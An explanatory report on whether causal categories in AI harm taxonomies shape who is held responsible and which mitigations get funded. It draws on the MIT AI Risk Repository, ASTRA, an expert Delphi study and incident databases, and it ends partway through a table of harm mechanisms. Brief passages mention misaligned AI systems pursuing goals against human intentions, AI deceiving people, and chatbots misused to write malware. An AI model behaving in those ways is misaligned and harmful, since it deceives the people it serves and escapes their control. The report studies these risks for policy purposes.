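# Causal categories in AI harm taxonomies and the funding of mitigations

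## What causal categories are and how they could direct money

An AI harm taxonomy sorts the harms of artificial intelligence systems into named classes. Some taxonomies group harms by severity, by the people who suffer them, or by subject, such as privacy or child safety. Many use causal categories, which sort harms by whether a person misused the system, a person used it for a job its makers never meant it to do, or the system itself went wrong. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), the proceedings of a meeting of more than 45 AI specialists, names "accountability and causality" as one of three things that taxonomies often cover, alongside the domain of a risk and its consequences.

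That pairing of accountability with causality reflects a common assumption that people who know how a harm came about also know who should have prevented it, what remedy would work and who should pay. If the assumption holds, research grants, company safety teams and legal duties would all follow from the choice of category. But categories may be little more than labels that officials and companies attach to decisions they have made for other reasons. A category influences these decisions only if responsibility or funding would have been assigned differently without it.

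### Roles, incidents and the three main categories

Most accounts of an AI harm involve four parties. The developer is the organisation that builds the model or system. (European Union law uses the term "provider", meaning whoever places the system on the market under its own name.) The deployer puts the system to use in its own activities or services, as a bank does when it screens loan applications with bought-in software. The user operates the system or converses with it. The affected person suffers the harm or is at risk of it, and may never have used the system, as with the bank's loan applicants. François and colleagues criticise discussions of AI safety for focusing on direct users and neglecting the people whose lives a system's decisions affect.

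An incident is a recorded event in which an AI system contributed to actual harm, though some collections also include near misses. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on the dangers of AI (Grey and Segerie, 2025), reports that the public AI Incident Database holds more than 1,000 cases in which AI systems "caused or nearly caused harm". A risk is a harm that may happen, and many taxonomies sort risks rather than incidents. A mitigation is a measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe, such as testing, limits on access, training or redress for the people harmed.

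Misuse, in the strict sense, is using an AI system to do harm against the developer's stated intentions, as when a criminal gets a chatbot to write malware. Many writers use the word more broadly. François and colleagues, for example, write of users who "unknowingly misuse" a system, and count the result as unintentional harm. Beyond-scope use means using a system, usually without malice, for a task or in a setting that its makers did not design it for or that no one approved. EU law has a related concept, the "intended purpose", which the provider sets. System failure covers harm from an error, malfunction, bias or unintended behaviour of the system itself. Some taxonomies are finer, including one with six mechanisms of harm, but these three categories recur most often in arguments about who should act.

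The boundaries are hardest to draw for general-purpose systems. François and colleagues compare such a system to a hammer, which its owner can use as a weapon or swing carelessly. A dosing calculator has one purpose, so it is easy to see when someone uses it for something else. A chatbot that will answer almost any question has no such obvious limit, and its scope depends heavily on the developer's terms of service.

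### From a named cause to a budget

The claim that causal categories direct money rests on a chain of four steps:

1. Someone names a cause.
2. The named cause makes a particular actor responsible.
3. That actor's responsibility favours a certain type of measure.
4. Someone assigns a budget to the measure.

"Budget" here includes public grants, the salaries of a company's safety staff, and the cost of complying with a new legal duty.

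In an invented case, a small clinic subscribes to a general-purpose chatbot, which the staff use to draft letters. A nurse asks it to work out a weight-based dose for a child who weighs 44 pounds, or about 20 kilograms. The chatbot treats the 44 as kilograms and returns 2.2 times the correct dose. The nurse gives that dose, and the child falls seriously ill. The developer's terms of service forbid using the chatbot for medical dosing, but the clinic has never told its staff.

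| Label | What it picks out | Responsible party | Remedy | Likely payer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse (loose sense) | The nurse broke the terms of service | User | Detecting and blocking dosing requests; discipline | Developer for the detection; nurse or clinic for any penalty |
| Beyond-scope use | The clinic let a writing tool into clinical work | Deployer | Purchasing rules, staff training, dedicated dosing software | Clinic, or the health service that funds it |
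| System failure | The chatbot confused pounds with kilograms | Developer | Tests of unit conversion, correction of the model, compensation | Developer or its insurer; research funders for work on reliability |

Each description is true of the same evening, though misuse fits only in the loose sense, because the nurse meant no harm. A developer facing a compensation claim would have a motive to prefer that sense. None of the labels refers to the child. Compensation comes up under system failure, but the child needs it just as much whichever label is used.

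The misuse row also shows that one party can be blamed for a harm while another bears the cost of preventing it. Under that label, the nurse is at fault, but only the developer can watch for dosing requests across all its customers' accounts. Ethicists distinguish backward-looking responsibility, which is blame for a harm that has already happened, from forward-looking responsibility, which is the task of preventing harm. In *The Food Warden*, a study of how people distribute responsibilities for a synthetic biology product, participants gave a meat retailer only limited responsibility for prevention. But after a scenario in which children fell ill, most of them blamed the retailer rather than, for example, the product's developers.

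One explanation the study considers is that people blame proximate causes, which are closest to the harm and attract attention first. Thinking about prevention may direct their attention to distal causes, which occur earlier and often matter more for avoiding a repeat. This is a hypothesis about one group of participants, but if it holds more widely, it weakens the link between naming a cause and choosing a preventive measure. The nurse's decision is the proximate cause of the overdose and the chatbot's handling of units is a more distal one, so a taxonomy that records the proximate cause could be accurate but a poor guide to spending on prevention.

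### The chain in published taxonomies

Part of the chain appears in print, in a table. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes risks along seven dimensions and attaches a list of measures to the values of each. One dimension is intent, and it has two values. For intentional risks Chin lists six measures:

- "know your customer" checks, of the sort that banks run on new clients
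- detection and disruption of malicious uses
- stronger model security
- stronger cybersecurity
- safety cases, or structured arguments backed by evidence, for the safeguards against misuse
- governance of AI as a dual-use technology, one that serves both beneficial and harmful ends

For unintentional risks Chin lists two: better accountability mechanisms, and analysis of the causes of failure in AI incidents.

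The table matches each named cause to a type of measure, but it does not state who should carry out the measure or fund it. Some entries imply an actor, since only a company with customers can check who those customers are. "Improve accountability mechanisms" implies no particular actor, so it leaves open who is responsible. Chin ties each measure to existing literature, so the six-to-two split may reflect how much others had already written about stopping malicious users rather than a judgement about priorities.

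A funder could not use this table to choose between training the clinic's staff and testing the developer's model, because it has only two values for intent and counts both beyond-scope use and system failure as unintentional. (Chin writes about catastrophes on the scale of several million deaths, so the comparison tests the table's logic, not the paper.) Chin's other dimensions recover some of the difference. Where a model fails at something people want from it, the listed measure is to create trustworthy AI. Where a risk arises from humans and AI in combination, it is a framework for human-AI collaboration. Together, the dimensions would give four measures for the overdose, but the tables do not rank them, so a funder with money for only one would have to choose on some other basis.

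Grey and Segerie tie cause to responsibility more openly. They sort risks "by causal responsibility", meaning who or what bears primary responsibility, and say this "helps identify where interventions might be most effective". Misuse risks come from people who deliberately use AI to cause harm. Misalignment risks come from AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human intentions. Systemic risks come from how AI interacts with economies, institutions and other complex systems, without any single actor intending the result.

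In two of these three classes, however, the responsible party cannot pay, because an AI system has no budget and, as Grey and Segerie write, responsibility in the systemic class is spread across many actors and systems. Requiring a developer to fund testing because its system misbehaved takes a separate legal or political decision that developers are responsible for what their systems do. The clinic's overdose also has no obvious place in the scheme, because nobody intended harm and the chatbot was not pursuing an aim of its own. It comes closest to "accidents", which Grey and Segerie treat as an amplifier of other risks rather than a class. They concede that most real risks combine several causes and that they chose the division for explanatory purposes. It may serve those purposes well and still be a poor way to allocate money.

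François and colleagues address the difficulty with a category, "inappropriate deployments", in which they consider both the builder and the user responsible. It covers cases in which someone puts an immature system into service, or in which people come to harm because they misunderstood what a model does. They also point to functional failures in health care after premature deployment, such as faulty audio transcription and text summaries. The clinic would fit here better than in either of the other schemes, but the category doesn't specify how the builder and the user should split the cost.

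### Stone's theory of causal stories

The idea that naming a cause is a way of handing out duties is much older than AI policy. The political scientist Deborah Stone set it out in "Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas", an article in Political Science Quarterly (1989). A causal story is an account of how a bad condition came about and, by implication, of who could put it right. Stone distinguished four types, and the textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* illustrates each of them:

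- In an accidental story, the harm is nobody's fault. Hurricanes and fires are examples.
- In an intentional story, someone knowingly caused the harm, as cigarette makers did when they kept selling tobacco after seeing evidence of its dangers.
- In a mechanical story, the harm comes through things that have no will of their own but that humans designed, programmed or trained to produce certain results. People who carry out the will of others automatically also belong here.
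- In an inadvertent story, a well-meant action has unintended consequences. The No Child Left Behind Act, a US law of 2001 that aimed to close gaps in school achievement, led to "teaching to the test".

The chapter's example of a mechanical story resembles an AI incident. In 2018 the state of Hawaii sent out a false warning of an incoming missile. Human error directly caused the warning, but officials blamed the delay in correcting it on a flaw in the alert system, so the event supported causal stories about both a person and a machine.

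Stone's types map onto the AI categories fairly well. Strict misuse is an intentional story, and beyond-scope use is usually an inadvertent one. System failure can be a mechanical or an accidental story, depending on how the speaker explains it. If the speaker attributes the chatbot's error to choices about design and testing, the story is mechanical and the developer is responsible. If the speaker describes the error as an unforeseeable quirk of a complicated technology, the story is accidental and no one is responsible. The label "system failure" covers both stories, but which one is told may determine whether anyone pays.

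Stone argues more broadly that actors compete to establish one causal story over the others. Any harm has many causes, and people can choose which to address. The course notes *Science, Politics, & Environmental Policy* summarise her article as saying that different choices "locate the responsibility and burden of reform differently". In a later book (2002), quoted in Warnement's *Defining, Explaining and Testing the Role of Focusing Events in Policy Change* (2015), Stone wrote that the opposing sides act as if they were looking for the true cause while they struggle over which idea will guide policy. She called these conflicts "fights about the possibility of control and the assignment of responsibility". A successful story also gives some actors standing as "fixers", which is probably the part of the theory most directly relevant to funding. If policymakers come to see AI harm mainly as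 misuse, they would naturally hire security specialists, whereas seeing it mainly as system failure would favour people who test and repair models.

Experiments offer some support for the psychology behind this. In *Causal Narratives*, Charles and Kendall (2025) gave participants stories, some of them potentially wrong, about how variables were causally related. The stories changed decisions in ways that rational theory does not predict, though responses varied widely between people. *Participatory Research to Build Narrative Power* reports an experiment on blame for the cost and complexity of US health care. Participants who read a story about unaffordable care blamed patients less than a control group did (an average score of 2.05 against 2.33). Those who read the dominant narrative scored 2.48, but that difference from the control group could easily be due to chance. These experiments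 tested individuals reading a story, often with no stake in the outcome, whereas a ministry setting a research budget has to deal with lawyers, lobbyists and the previous year's spending plan.

### The rival view: interests, events and available solutions

On the rival view, the choice of measure largely comes before the choice of causal category. Organisations already have measures they know how to carry out and want funded. When an event gives them a chance to seek funding, they describe its cause in whatever way fits their measure. In the clinic's case, a company that sells monitoring software would call the cause misuse, while a professional body that runs courses for nurses would call it beyond-scope use. The category would then result from the competition for funding and explain little about who won it.

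John Kingdon's multiple streams framework, which Warnement uses to study natural disasters, is a well-known version of this account in political science. The three streams are problems, politics (elections and public opinion) and policy ideas. An issue reaches the agenda when at least two of them come together in a "window of opportunity", which focusing events such as disasters and crises help to open. The solutions often exist beforehand. Warnement cites research by Thomas Birkland on aviation security after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which found that many of the measures were already "on the shelf" because of earlier debates about the Pan Am 103 and TWA 800 disasters. On this account, the existing proposals would have been a better guide to the new spending than how officials classified the attacks.

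Interests can also shape the categories. François and colleagues acknowledge that existing taxonomies "likely overrepresent the perspectives of AI system developers". If so, a close match between a taxonomy and funding would be weak evidence that the taxonomy steered the funding, because the developers' outlook could have produced both.

Policy can also diverge from the prevailing causal story. *Measles, Media and Memory* applies Stone's types to American newspaper coverage of measles. Journalists first treated the disease as an accident of nature, then wrote about inadvertent causes, such as parents who did not understand the value of vaccination and politicians who cut programmes without foreseeing the result. Most recently they wrote about an intentional cause, people who deliberately spread or believed misinformation. Stone had associated inadvertent stories with liberals and intentional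 ones with conservatives, so by her reckoning the coverage moved to the right. Vaccination policy moved the other way, with a larger federal role in oversight and provision and more local authority to require vaccination. The counter-example is useful but imperfect, because compulsory vaccination is a fairly natural response to a story about deliberate refusal, whatever its political colour.

The two views overlap more than this contrast implies. Stone never supposed that causal stories were disinterested, and Warnement draws on both her and Kingdon. The two views differ on whether a category, once established, has an effect of its own. Campbell (2002) reviewed research on ideas and policymaking and concluded that scholars needed to specify much better how ideas affect policy. The same is true of research on AI taxonomies.

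### Testing whether a category steers

Suppose that, a year after the overdose, the health ministry in the clinic's country pays for courses that teach nurses when not to rely on chatbots. Its strategy paper refers to a taxonomy that has a class for beyond-scope use. Four tests help show whether that class influenced the ministry's decision to fund the courses.

The easiest test to apply is whether a policy document cites the taxonomy. A citation shows that officials knew of the taxonomy but not that they used it, since a civil servant can add a reference just before publication. A more demanding test is whether a budget line or a legal duty uses one of the taxonomy's categories. For example, if the ministry's funding rules cover training to prevent beyond-scope use but exclude proposals about faulty software, an applicant's eligibility depends on which category the proposal addresses.

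The category also has to come before the decision. If the ministry was already planning the courses when the taxonomy appeared, it may have used the taxonomy to justify them, but it cannot have got the idea there. Even when the order is right, the hardest test is whether something else could explain the result. Newspaper coverage of the child's illness might have been enough to make the ministry act. The nurses' professional body might have lobbied for the courses, or the ministry might have chosen training because it already employed trainers and had nobody who could test a language model. The most convincing evidence would come from a comparison, such as a similar ministry that faced a similar case without the category, or a funder that changed its categories while its staff, budget and political pressures stayed much the same.

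## The MIT AI Risk Repository: sorting risks by entity, intent and timing

The AI Risk Repository is a public database of risks drawn from existing taxonomies, maintained by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, which holds 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The repository sorts the risks twice, by cause and by type of harm, and the paper recommends that organisations use the two classifications to "inform resource allocation decisions".

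### How the database came together

The team began in April 2024 by searching seven preprint servers and Scopus, an index of academic publications. These searches, along with references they followed up and suggestions from experts, produced 17,288 articles. Two reviewers screened titles and abstracts using software that learns from their decisions and moves promising articles to the front of the queue, so they could stop after screening 7,945. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Experts later recommended another 122, and the team added 31 of them.

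The team wanted broad classifications, so it left out documents limited to one sector, place or type of risk. A taxonomy of errors in medical AI, for example, would not qualify. It also left out documents not in English. The field is young, with all but five of the 74 included documents appearing after 2020, and 26 of the 74 are preprints.

The researchers copied each risk into the database as it appeared in its source, and linked to that source. A risk that appears in twenty taxonomies can therefore have twenty entries, perhaps under different names.

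To classify the causes, the team chose an existing taxonomy close to what it needed, tried it on a sample of risks, and revised it until the risks fitted. TheVSC starting point was a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which classifies dangerous AI systems by when they become dangerous (before or after deployment) and why. The danger comes either from outside the system, through a person's purpose, a person's mistake or the environment, or from the system itself. Three rounds of revision produced the team's Causal Taxonomy, which classifies every risk by the answers to three questions.

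| Question | Class | Meaning | Share of coded risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | A human decision or action causes the risk | 38% |
| | AI | A decision or action by an AI system causes it | 42% |
| | Other | It arises from human-AI interaction, or the source leaves the cause unclear | 21% |
| Intent | Intentional | The risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal | 35% |
| | Unintentional | It is an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal | 35% |
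| | Other | The source does not make the intent clear | about 30% |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | The risk occurs before deployment | 13% |
| | Post-deployment | It occurs after training and deployment | 62% |
| | Other | It spans both phases, or the source gives no clear time | 25% |

The percentages refer to the 1,480 risks that the team could code. (The entity shares add up to 101% because of rounding, and the paper gives the human share as 37% in one place.) The percentages have hardly changed as the database has grown. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) described an earlier version with 1,612 risks from 65 taxonomies, where the split was 41% AI, 39% human and 20% other.

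The 42% figure is the share of risks that taxonomy writers describe as something an AI system does, not the share that AI systems cause in the world. A scenario that has never happened counts as much as a fraud that happens daily, and the database does not record likelihood or severity. The coders also avoided inferring anything that the source did not state, so the shares measure how a group of mostly recent writers talk about causes. The shares are still useful for studying how causal stories steer funding, because those stories are also a matter of how people talk, but they would be a poor basis for splitting a budget 42 to 38.

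### Coding three risks

Slattery and colleagues give the example of someone who uses a language model to write fake news for political gain. This is misuse in the strict sense, and it is easy to code. In their taxonomy, the entity is human because a person decides to do it, the intent is intentional because that person wants to deceive, and the timing is post-deployment because the model is already in use.

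A language model that leaks personal details from its training data is slightly harder to classify. The model produces the leak, so the entity is AI. Nobody intended it, so the intent is unintentional, and it happens when people use the model, so the timing is post-deployment. But the model could leak the details only because a developer had put them in the training data. If a source had described the risk as "developers train models on personal data without consent", the entity would be human and the timing pre-deployment, although the privacy problem and the remedy might be the same.

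The clinic's overdose shows how far the wording matters. Suppose that three taxonomies each include a risk of this kind:

- "Chatbots give wrong doses." The entity is AI and the intent unintentional.
- "Nurses rely on chatbots for doses." The entity is human and the intent unintentional.
- "Doses go wrong when nurses and chatbots work together." The entity is other, since the risk comes from the interaction.

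All three are post-deployment. In each case the entity matches the grammatical subject of the sentence, as expected when coders are told to follow the source's presentation. This rule keeps the coders' own opinions out of the data, but it also means that the entity class records only the source's view of who caused something, so readers can't use it to settle a dispute about the cause.

None of the causal classes corresponds exactly to misuse, beyond-scope use or system failure. The closest match for misuse is the combination of human, intentional and post-deployment, but that would also include a bank that knowingly runs a discriminatory lending model. An AI system can count as acting intentionally if a source describes it as deceiving people in pursuit of a goal.

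The familiar causal labels appear in the repository's other classification, the Domain Taxonomy, which sorts risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Most of the domains are types of harm or subject areas, such as misinformation, or privacy and security, but "malicious actors and misuse" and "AI system safety, failures, and limitations" are causal. The subdomain "overreliance and unsafe use" includes inappropriate use of AI in critical situations such as a medical emergency, which is close to beyond-scope use. Anyone who uses only the list of domains therefore still adopts some causal categories, even though Slattery and colleagues present the list as a classification of effects.

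### What "human" leaves out

The human class covers the engineer who chose the training data, the manager who bought the system, the customer who typed the prompt and the criminal who wanted the malware. The differences between them matter to someone deciding whom to regulate or what to fund. Timing helps a little to distinguish them. A human who causes a risk before deployment is probably a developer, but after deployment it could be anyone, including a developer who releases a faulty update, and 62% of the coded risks are post-deployment.

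The scheme's origins probably explain part of this. Yampolskiy wanted to know how a machine becomes dangerous, and separating people from machines may be enough to answer that question. Slattery and colleagues had a broader aim but kept the same basic division. They acknowledge that it is a simplification, since many risks arise from people and AI systems together. The "other" class does not solve the problem, because it mixes risks that a source explicitly attributes to interaction with risks whose cause the source left vague. The definition on the project's website, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, refers only to "some other reason or ambiguous" and does not mention interaction.

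Different people might also apply the classes inconsistently. One reviewer coded each risk and discussed it with the team where relevant. Slattery and colleagues point out that nobody has yet tested whether coders outside the team would reach the same answers.

These gaps matter most where the paper moves from causes to measures. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address the risks from human decisions "through training requirements" and the risks from AI actions "through technical standards". This simple matching of remedy to cause fails quite easily. Training might have helped the nurse, but a lack of training did not cause the fake news, and a developer who puts personal data into a model may need a legal prohibition more than a course. Technical standards, meanwhile, have to be carried out by human developers. Slattery and colleagues make nearly the same point elsewhere,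 noting that many "AI risks" require human intervention during design, development or governance.

### Astra: from "caused by" to "responsible for"

Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues (2026) reused the causal taxonomy and tried to make its entity class more specific. Their white paper *ASTRA*, led by researchers at India's Ashoka University, proposes a risk database for digital public goods, such as government learning platforms. It begins with education and lending, and lists 37 specific types of risk, including caste bias in credit scoring. They credit the MIT repository as a template but criticise it as largely Western and commercial in focus.

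Astra keeps the three questions in modified form. It divides timing into three stages: development, deployment and usage. The entity is now whoever or whatever is responsible for the risk, rather than whoever or whatever caused it. Astra assigns responsibility to the AI system when a design flaw makes it fail, as when poor localisation causes a public service to malfunction, and to the end user when a person does harm on purpose, for instance by making deepfakes.

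Unfortunately, this fills the gap by treating the vague "human" as the end user, which leaves out the developer and deployer. Responsibility for a badly localised service then falls on the service itself rather than on the developer or deployer, who could hire a translator. The two rules also don't cover unintentional human error. Aggarwal and colleagues worry about front-line workers who blindly follow flawed farming advice from an AI system, but the rules don't make clear whether the worker, the agency that issued the tool or the system itself would be responsible. The clinic's case raises the same difficulty.

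The paper also gives a quite different account of deepfakes. In defining AI safety risks, Aggarwal and colleagues argue that when a user makes malicious deepfakes, the harm appears at the point of use but its root cause is a design deficiency, the lack of robust guardrails. Their practical test is that a risk is an AI safety risk if a new version of the AI could conceivably mitigate it. This suggests that mitigation falls to whoever can release a new version, normally the developer. Their list of example risks similarly includes school image tools that lack child-safe filters.

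One could reconcile the two accounts by saying that the end user is to blame for the deepfake and the developer can prevent the next one. This distinction between backward-looking and forward-looking responsibility is sensible, but Aggarwal and colleagues do not draw it. A ministry that read the example only in their causal taxonomy might fund investigations of users, while one that read it only in their definition might fund better filters.

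Astra has not yet been used to set a budget. Aggarwal and colleagues leave the causal variables out of their general list of risks because they think the values depend too much on the sector. They record them instead in separate databases for each domain. They plan to link every risk to the relevant laws and estimate its frequency and severity, so that the scores could inform insurance premiums, banks' capital buffers or decisions to approve a model. If these plans were adopted, the categories would have financial consequences.

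### From the repository to government documents

Governments wanted a shared vocabulary for AI risk before the repository existed. In a 2022 joint roadmap quoted by Slattery and colleagues, the US-EU Trade and Technology Council called shared terminologies and taxonomies "essential for operationalizing trustworthy AI". The repository could meet that demand, but the roadmap predates it by two years and so is not evidence of its influence. In their advice to policymakers, Slattery and colleagues describe how regulators could use the taxonomies, for example to support compliance with the EU's AI Act, but give no example of a regulator that has based a duty or a budget line on them.

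A related project, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, uses language models to classify laws, regulations, standards and similar government documents by which of the repository's risks they cover. The documents come from AGORA, an archive run by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. A pilot covered more than 950 documents. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* reports that the researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents during the pilot. The April 2026 update covers more than 1,000 documents, using a snapshot of the archive from 23 March. A newsletter summary of the update, also titled *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (learnbydoingwithsteven, 2026), reports that the team also replaced a five-point scale with a three-point one (no, minimal or good coverage) to make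 the scores more reliable.

According to an older dashboard of the MIT AI Risk Initiative, these risks appear in the most documents:

- security vulnerabilities in AI systems, and attacks on them
- governance failure
- lack of capability or robustness
- loss of privacy
- lack of transparency

The least covered are the welfare and rights of AI systems, risks from multiple AI agents, the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort, the centralisation of power, and environmental harm. (The last is uncertain, because the dashboard pairs that name with the number of a different risk.)

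Two of the five most covered subdomains belong to the domain of system failures, and none belongs to "malicious actors and misuse". This gives little support to the idea that lawmakers think of AI harm mainly as misuse, though security attacks are also carried out by malicious people. Coverage also does not measure funding, since a bill that mentions robustness in passing may count towards coverage without funding any tests.

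The map allows a rough check on whether governments address the risks that taxonomy writers emphasise. In the earlier version of the repository, 41% of the frameworks covered the centralisation of power, compared with 33% for lack of transparency and 30% for governance failure. In the government documents, however, transparency and governance are among the most covered risks and the centralisation of power is among the least. This suggests that naming a risk in a taxonomy is not enough to put it on the legislative agenda. Legislators may find it easier to require a disclosure than to break up a concentration of power, as Kingdon's account of available solutions would predict.

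The comparison is only suggestive, however. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the archive consists predominantly of English-language proposals by US government bodies, most of them federal, so the pattern should not be generalized to the world, or even to enacted US law. The language model also tends to mark risks as covered when they aren't if a text contains governance-related language, which could easily inflate the count for governance failure. The team checks individual classifications and is still working on a systematic validation.

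Even perfect classifications would not show that the repository had influenced these texts, because the researchers applied its categories afterwards and the drafters may never have heard of it. The map also leaves out the Causal Taxonomy. According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), the classifications cover risks, actors, industry sectors, stages of the AI life cycle, legislative status and technical scope. To record whom a document addresses, the team added a separate list of actors instead of relying on the taxonomy's choice between human and AI. Others have used the repository's domains to sort incidents and company filings.

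### Whom experts hold responsible

The same group added a list of actors when it asked experts about responsibility. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which participants answer a survey anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The 272 experts, from 37 countries, completed up to three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 took part in all three. Each expert rated only the risks they had relevant knowledge of, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

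The study used the repository's 24 subdomains and seven types of actor: developers of general-purpose AI, developers of specialised AI, deployers, infrastructure providers (which supply computing power or data), governance actors (governments, regulators and standards bodies), users, and affected stakeholders. For each risk, the experts rated each actor's responsibility for addressing it from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Responsibility had three parts:

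- Obligation is how far the actor should take the lead in addressing the risk.
- Capability is how far the actor has the specialised skills and resources to do so.
- Causal influence is how far the actor causes or contributes to the resulting harm.

General-purpose developers received median responsibility ratings of 4 to 5 for nearly all of the risks. Governance actors received 4 to 5 for most risks, and affected stakeholders received 2 to 3 for most. Saeri and colleagues describe users as at most moderately responsible in their results, but later group them with deployers and infrastructure providers as bearing "moderate to high" responsibility across many risks. Either way, users rank well below developers. Users and affected stakeholders were rated the most vulnerable, with medians of 4 to 5 for nearly every risk, compared with 3 to 4 for developers.

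Malicious uses such as fraud and cyberattacks were among the risks on which the panel agreed most clearly that general-purpose developers were highly or primarily responsible. (Consensus required at least 90% of ratings to fall within one point of the median.) If calling a harm "misuse" moved responsibility to users, developers should have scored lower on these risks. The experts' main reason for assigning responsibility to developers was that a developer can restrict a model once and affect everybody who uses it, while measures further downstream come later and reach fewer people. One expert compared developers to social media platforms, which are "the best point of intervention" even though individuals are responsible for sharing misinformation.

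Some experts disagreed. An expert on discrimination argued that users should bear more responsibility than the developers of a general-purpose technology, just as knife makers aren't held responsible for stabbings because they would then make only blunt knives. Another, on toxic content, objected to treating users as innocent victims when many deliberately provoke the output. For cyberattacks, one expert considered deployers most responsible because they run the networks and respond to incidents. For overreliance, the risk closest to beyond-scope use, another held that deployers who ignore available safeguards are responsible for the result.

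An expert on fraud objected to the high ratings for governance actors, arguing that judges are not responsible for crimes and that regulators exist to make someone else address the risk. So the panel may have been using "responsible" in more than one sense.

The three-part definition makes that likely. An actor can score highly because it ought to act, because it is able to act or because it helped to cause the harm. The experts gave only one overall number, so the study cannot show that they assigned responsibility independently of cause. Some may have rated developers highly on fraud because they thought that releasing a capable model without safeguards contributes to fraud. Those experts would still be linking responsibility to cause, but with a different account of what causes misuse.

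Saeri and colleagues also explain causal influence in two ways. In the definition above, it means causing or contributing to the harm, but in their introduction, it belongs to whoever, "if they fail to act, allows the harm to materialize". A scammer has the most causal influence in the first sense, but the developer who could have blocked the scam may have the most in the second.

The user category is also difficult to interpret because it includes anyone who uses or relies on an AI system without significantly modifying it. Both a scammer and a pensioner who asks a chatbot about a suspicious email could count as users. The experts were rating responsibility for *addressing* the risk, and nobody expects scammers to address fraud, so a low rating for users is compatible with blaming the scammer entirely. The ratings do count against the narrower claim that developers no longer have to do much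 about a harm once it counts as misuse, since few of the experts on this panel seem to have believed it.

A direct test of the label's effect would have given two groups of experts the same harm under different names. The study's closest comparison is between two overlapping risks. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to cause harm, while "dangerous capabilities" covers what a system can do, whether the harm then comes through misuse, misalignment or accident. An AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could belong to both. The experts gave both a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5, and put the probability of a catastrophe within five years at 21.0% and 21.5% respectively if nobody adds new safeguards. So the misuse label does not seem to have changed how dangerous the experts thought the risk was. But the groups of raters differed, the two descriptions overlap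 heavily, and severity ratings don't measure responsibility.

The panel's makeup and the study's funding also matter. Only nine of the experts reported working for a frontier AI company, so most of those who assigned responsibility to developers were not assigning it to their own employer. A panel made up mainly of developers' employees might have assigned developers less responsibility. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which is more likely to deploy general-purpose AI than to develop it, funded the study and reviewed its design. Saeri and colleagues state that the bank had no influence on the data, the analysis or the reporting, and nothing in the results suggests otherwise.

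*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's summary of the study, concludes that voluntary action by developers is not enough and that AI needs rules such as liability, mandatory insurance or transparency requirements. That is a reasonable reading of the high ratings for both developers and governments, but the experts did not rate the effectiveness or cost of any particular measure. Their answers also leave open who should pay. A government that accepts its share of responsibility for fraud could fund research on detecting it or require developers to detect it at their own expense.

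## Incident databases and the count of causes

The MIT repository counts the causes that writers attribute to risks, whether or not any harm has occurred. Incident databases cover reported events, so a count of their causes seems a better guide to which mitigations to fund. The count's value depends on how the events reached the database and how someone chose a cause for each one.

### From news report to incident record

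Anyone can send the AI Incident Database a news article, court filing or other public document, and its editors decide whether the event belongs. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) explains that editors attach each document to an incident record, so ten articles about one crash produce one incident. The event must involve an alleged harm or near miss, and an AI system must have played an important part, so editors ask whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. A chatbot's false answer that nobody relies on usually fails this test, as does a service outage that only annoys customers.

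The word "incident" was chosen to be neutral about causes. *AI Incident Database*, a slide presentation on the website of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, rejects "failures" and "malfunctions" because they leave out intended harms, and "misuse" because it is too specific. Atherton and McGregor suggest misuse, failure and security as ways of analysing an incident, and one incident can fit several. They also define "deployer" unusually broadly, to include users and attackers, so a scammer who clones a voice and a bank that screens loan applications are both deployers in this database.

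The record is heavily skewed towards what English-language journalists notice. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed 962 incidents and found that the reports came almost exclusively from English-language media. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that large companies from English-speaking countries are over-represented. The AIAAIC repository (short for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), a similar collection, is skewed in the same way, with 46.9% of its incidents in the United States, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025).

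*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters between a harm and a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI contributed, record it and pass the record to someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition. The biases at each stage multiply. Suppose a viral deepfake has a 90% chance of passing each filter and an inconspicuous error in a credit-scoring model has a 50% chance. The deepfake then has a 53% chance of reaching the database, and the credit error has less than a 2% chance. The clinic's overdose might well stop at the second filter, if the hospital recorded it as an ordinary medication error.

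### CSET's six mechanisms of harm

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), published by Georgetown's CSET, used the database to study how AI deployment leads to harm. Hoffmann started with more than 200 incidents that earlier CSET research had examined closely, and looked for recurring patterns in the events between deployment and harm. This produced six mechanisms, which Hoffmann then checked against a new random sample of 200 incidents.

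| Mechanism | How the harm arises | Actor implied | Mitigation recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Someone builds a system for a harmful purpose | Developer, usually with the user's agreement | Bans on unacceptable uses; strict rules and independent oversight for accepted ones, such as weapons |
| Misuse | Someone uses a system maliciously, against its developer's intentions | User | Controls on outputs, restricted access, and tests of what the model could help a malicious user do |
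| Attacks on AI systems | A cyberattack changes what a system does or stops it working | Attacker | Security for the whole system, with backups in case one part fails |
| AI failure | The system makes an error, malfunctions, degrades or produces biased output | Developer and deployer | Testing, standards and audits; complaint procedures with human review |
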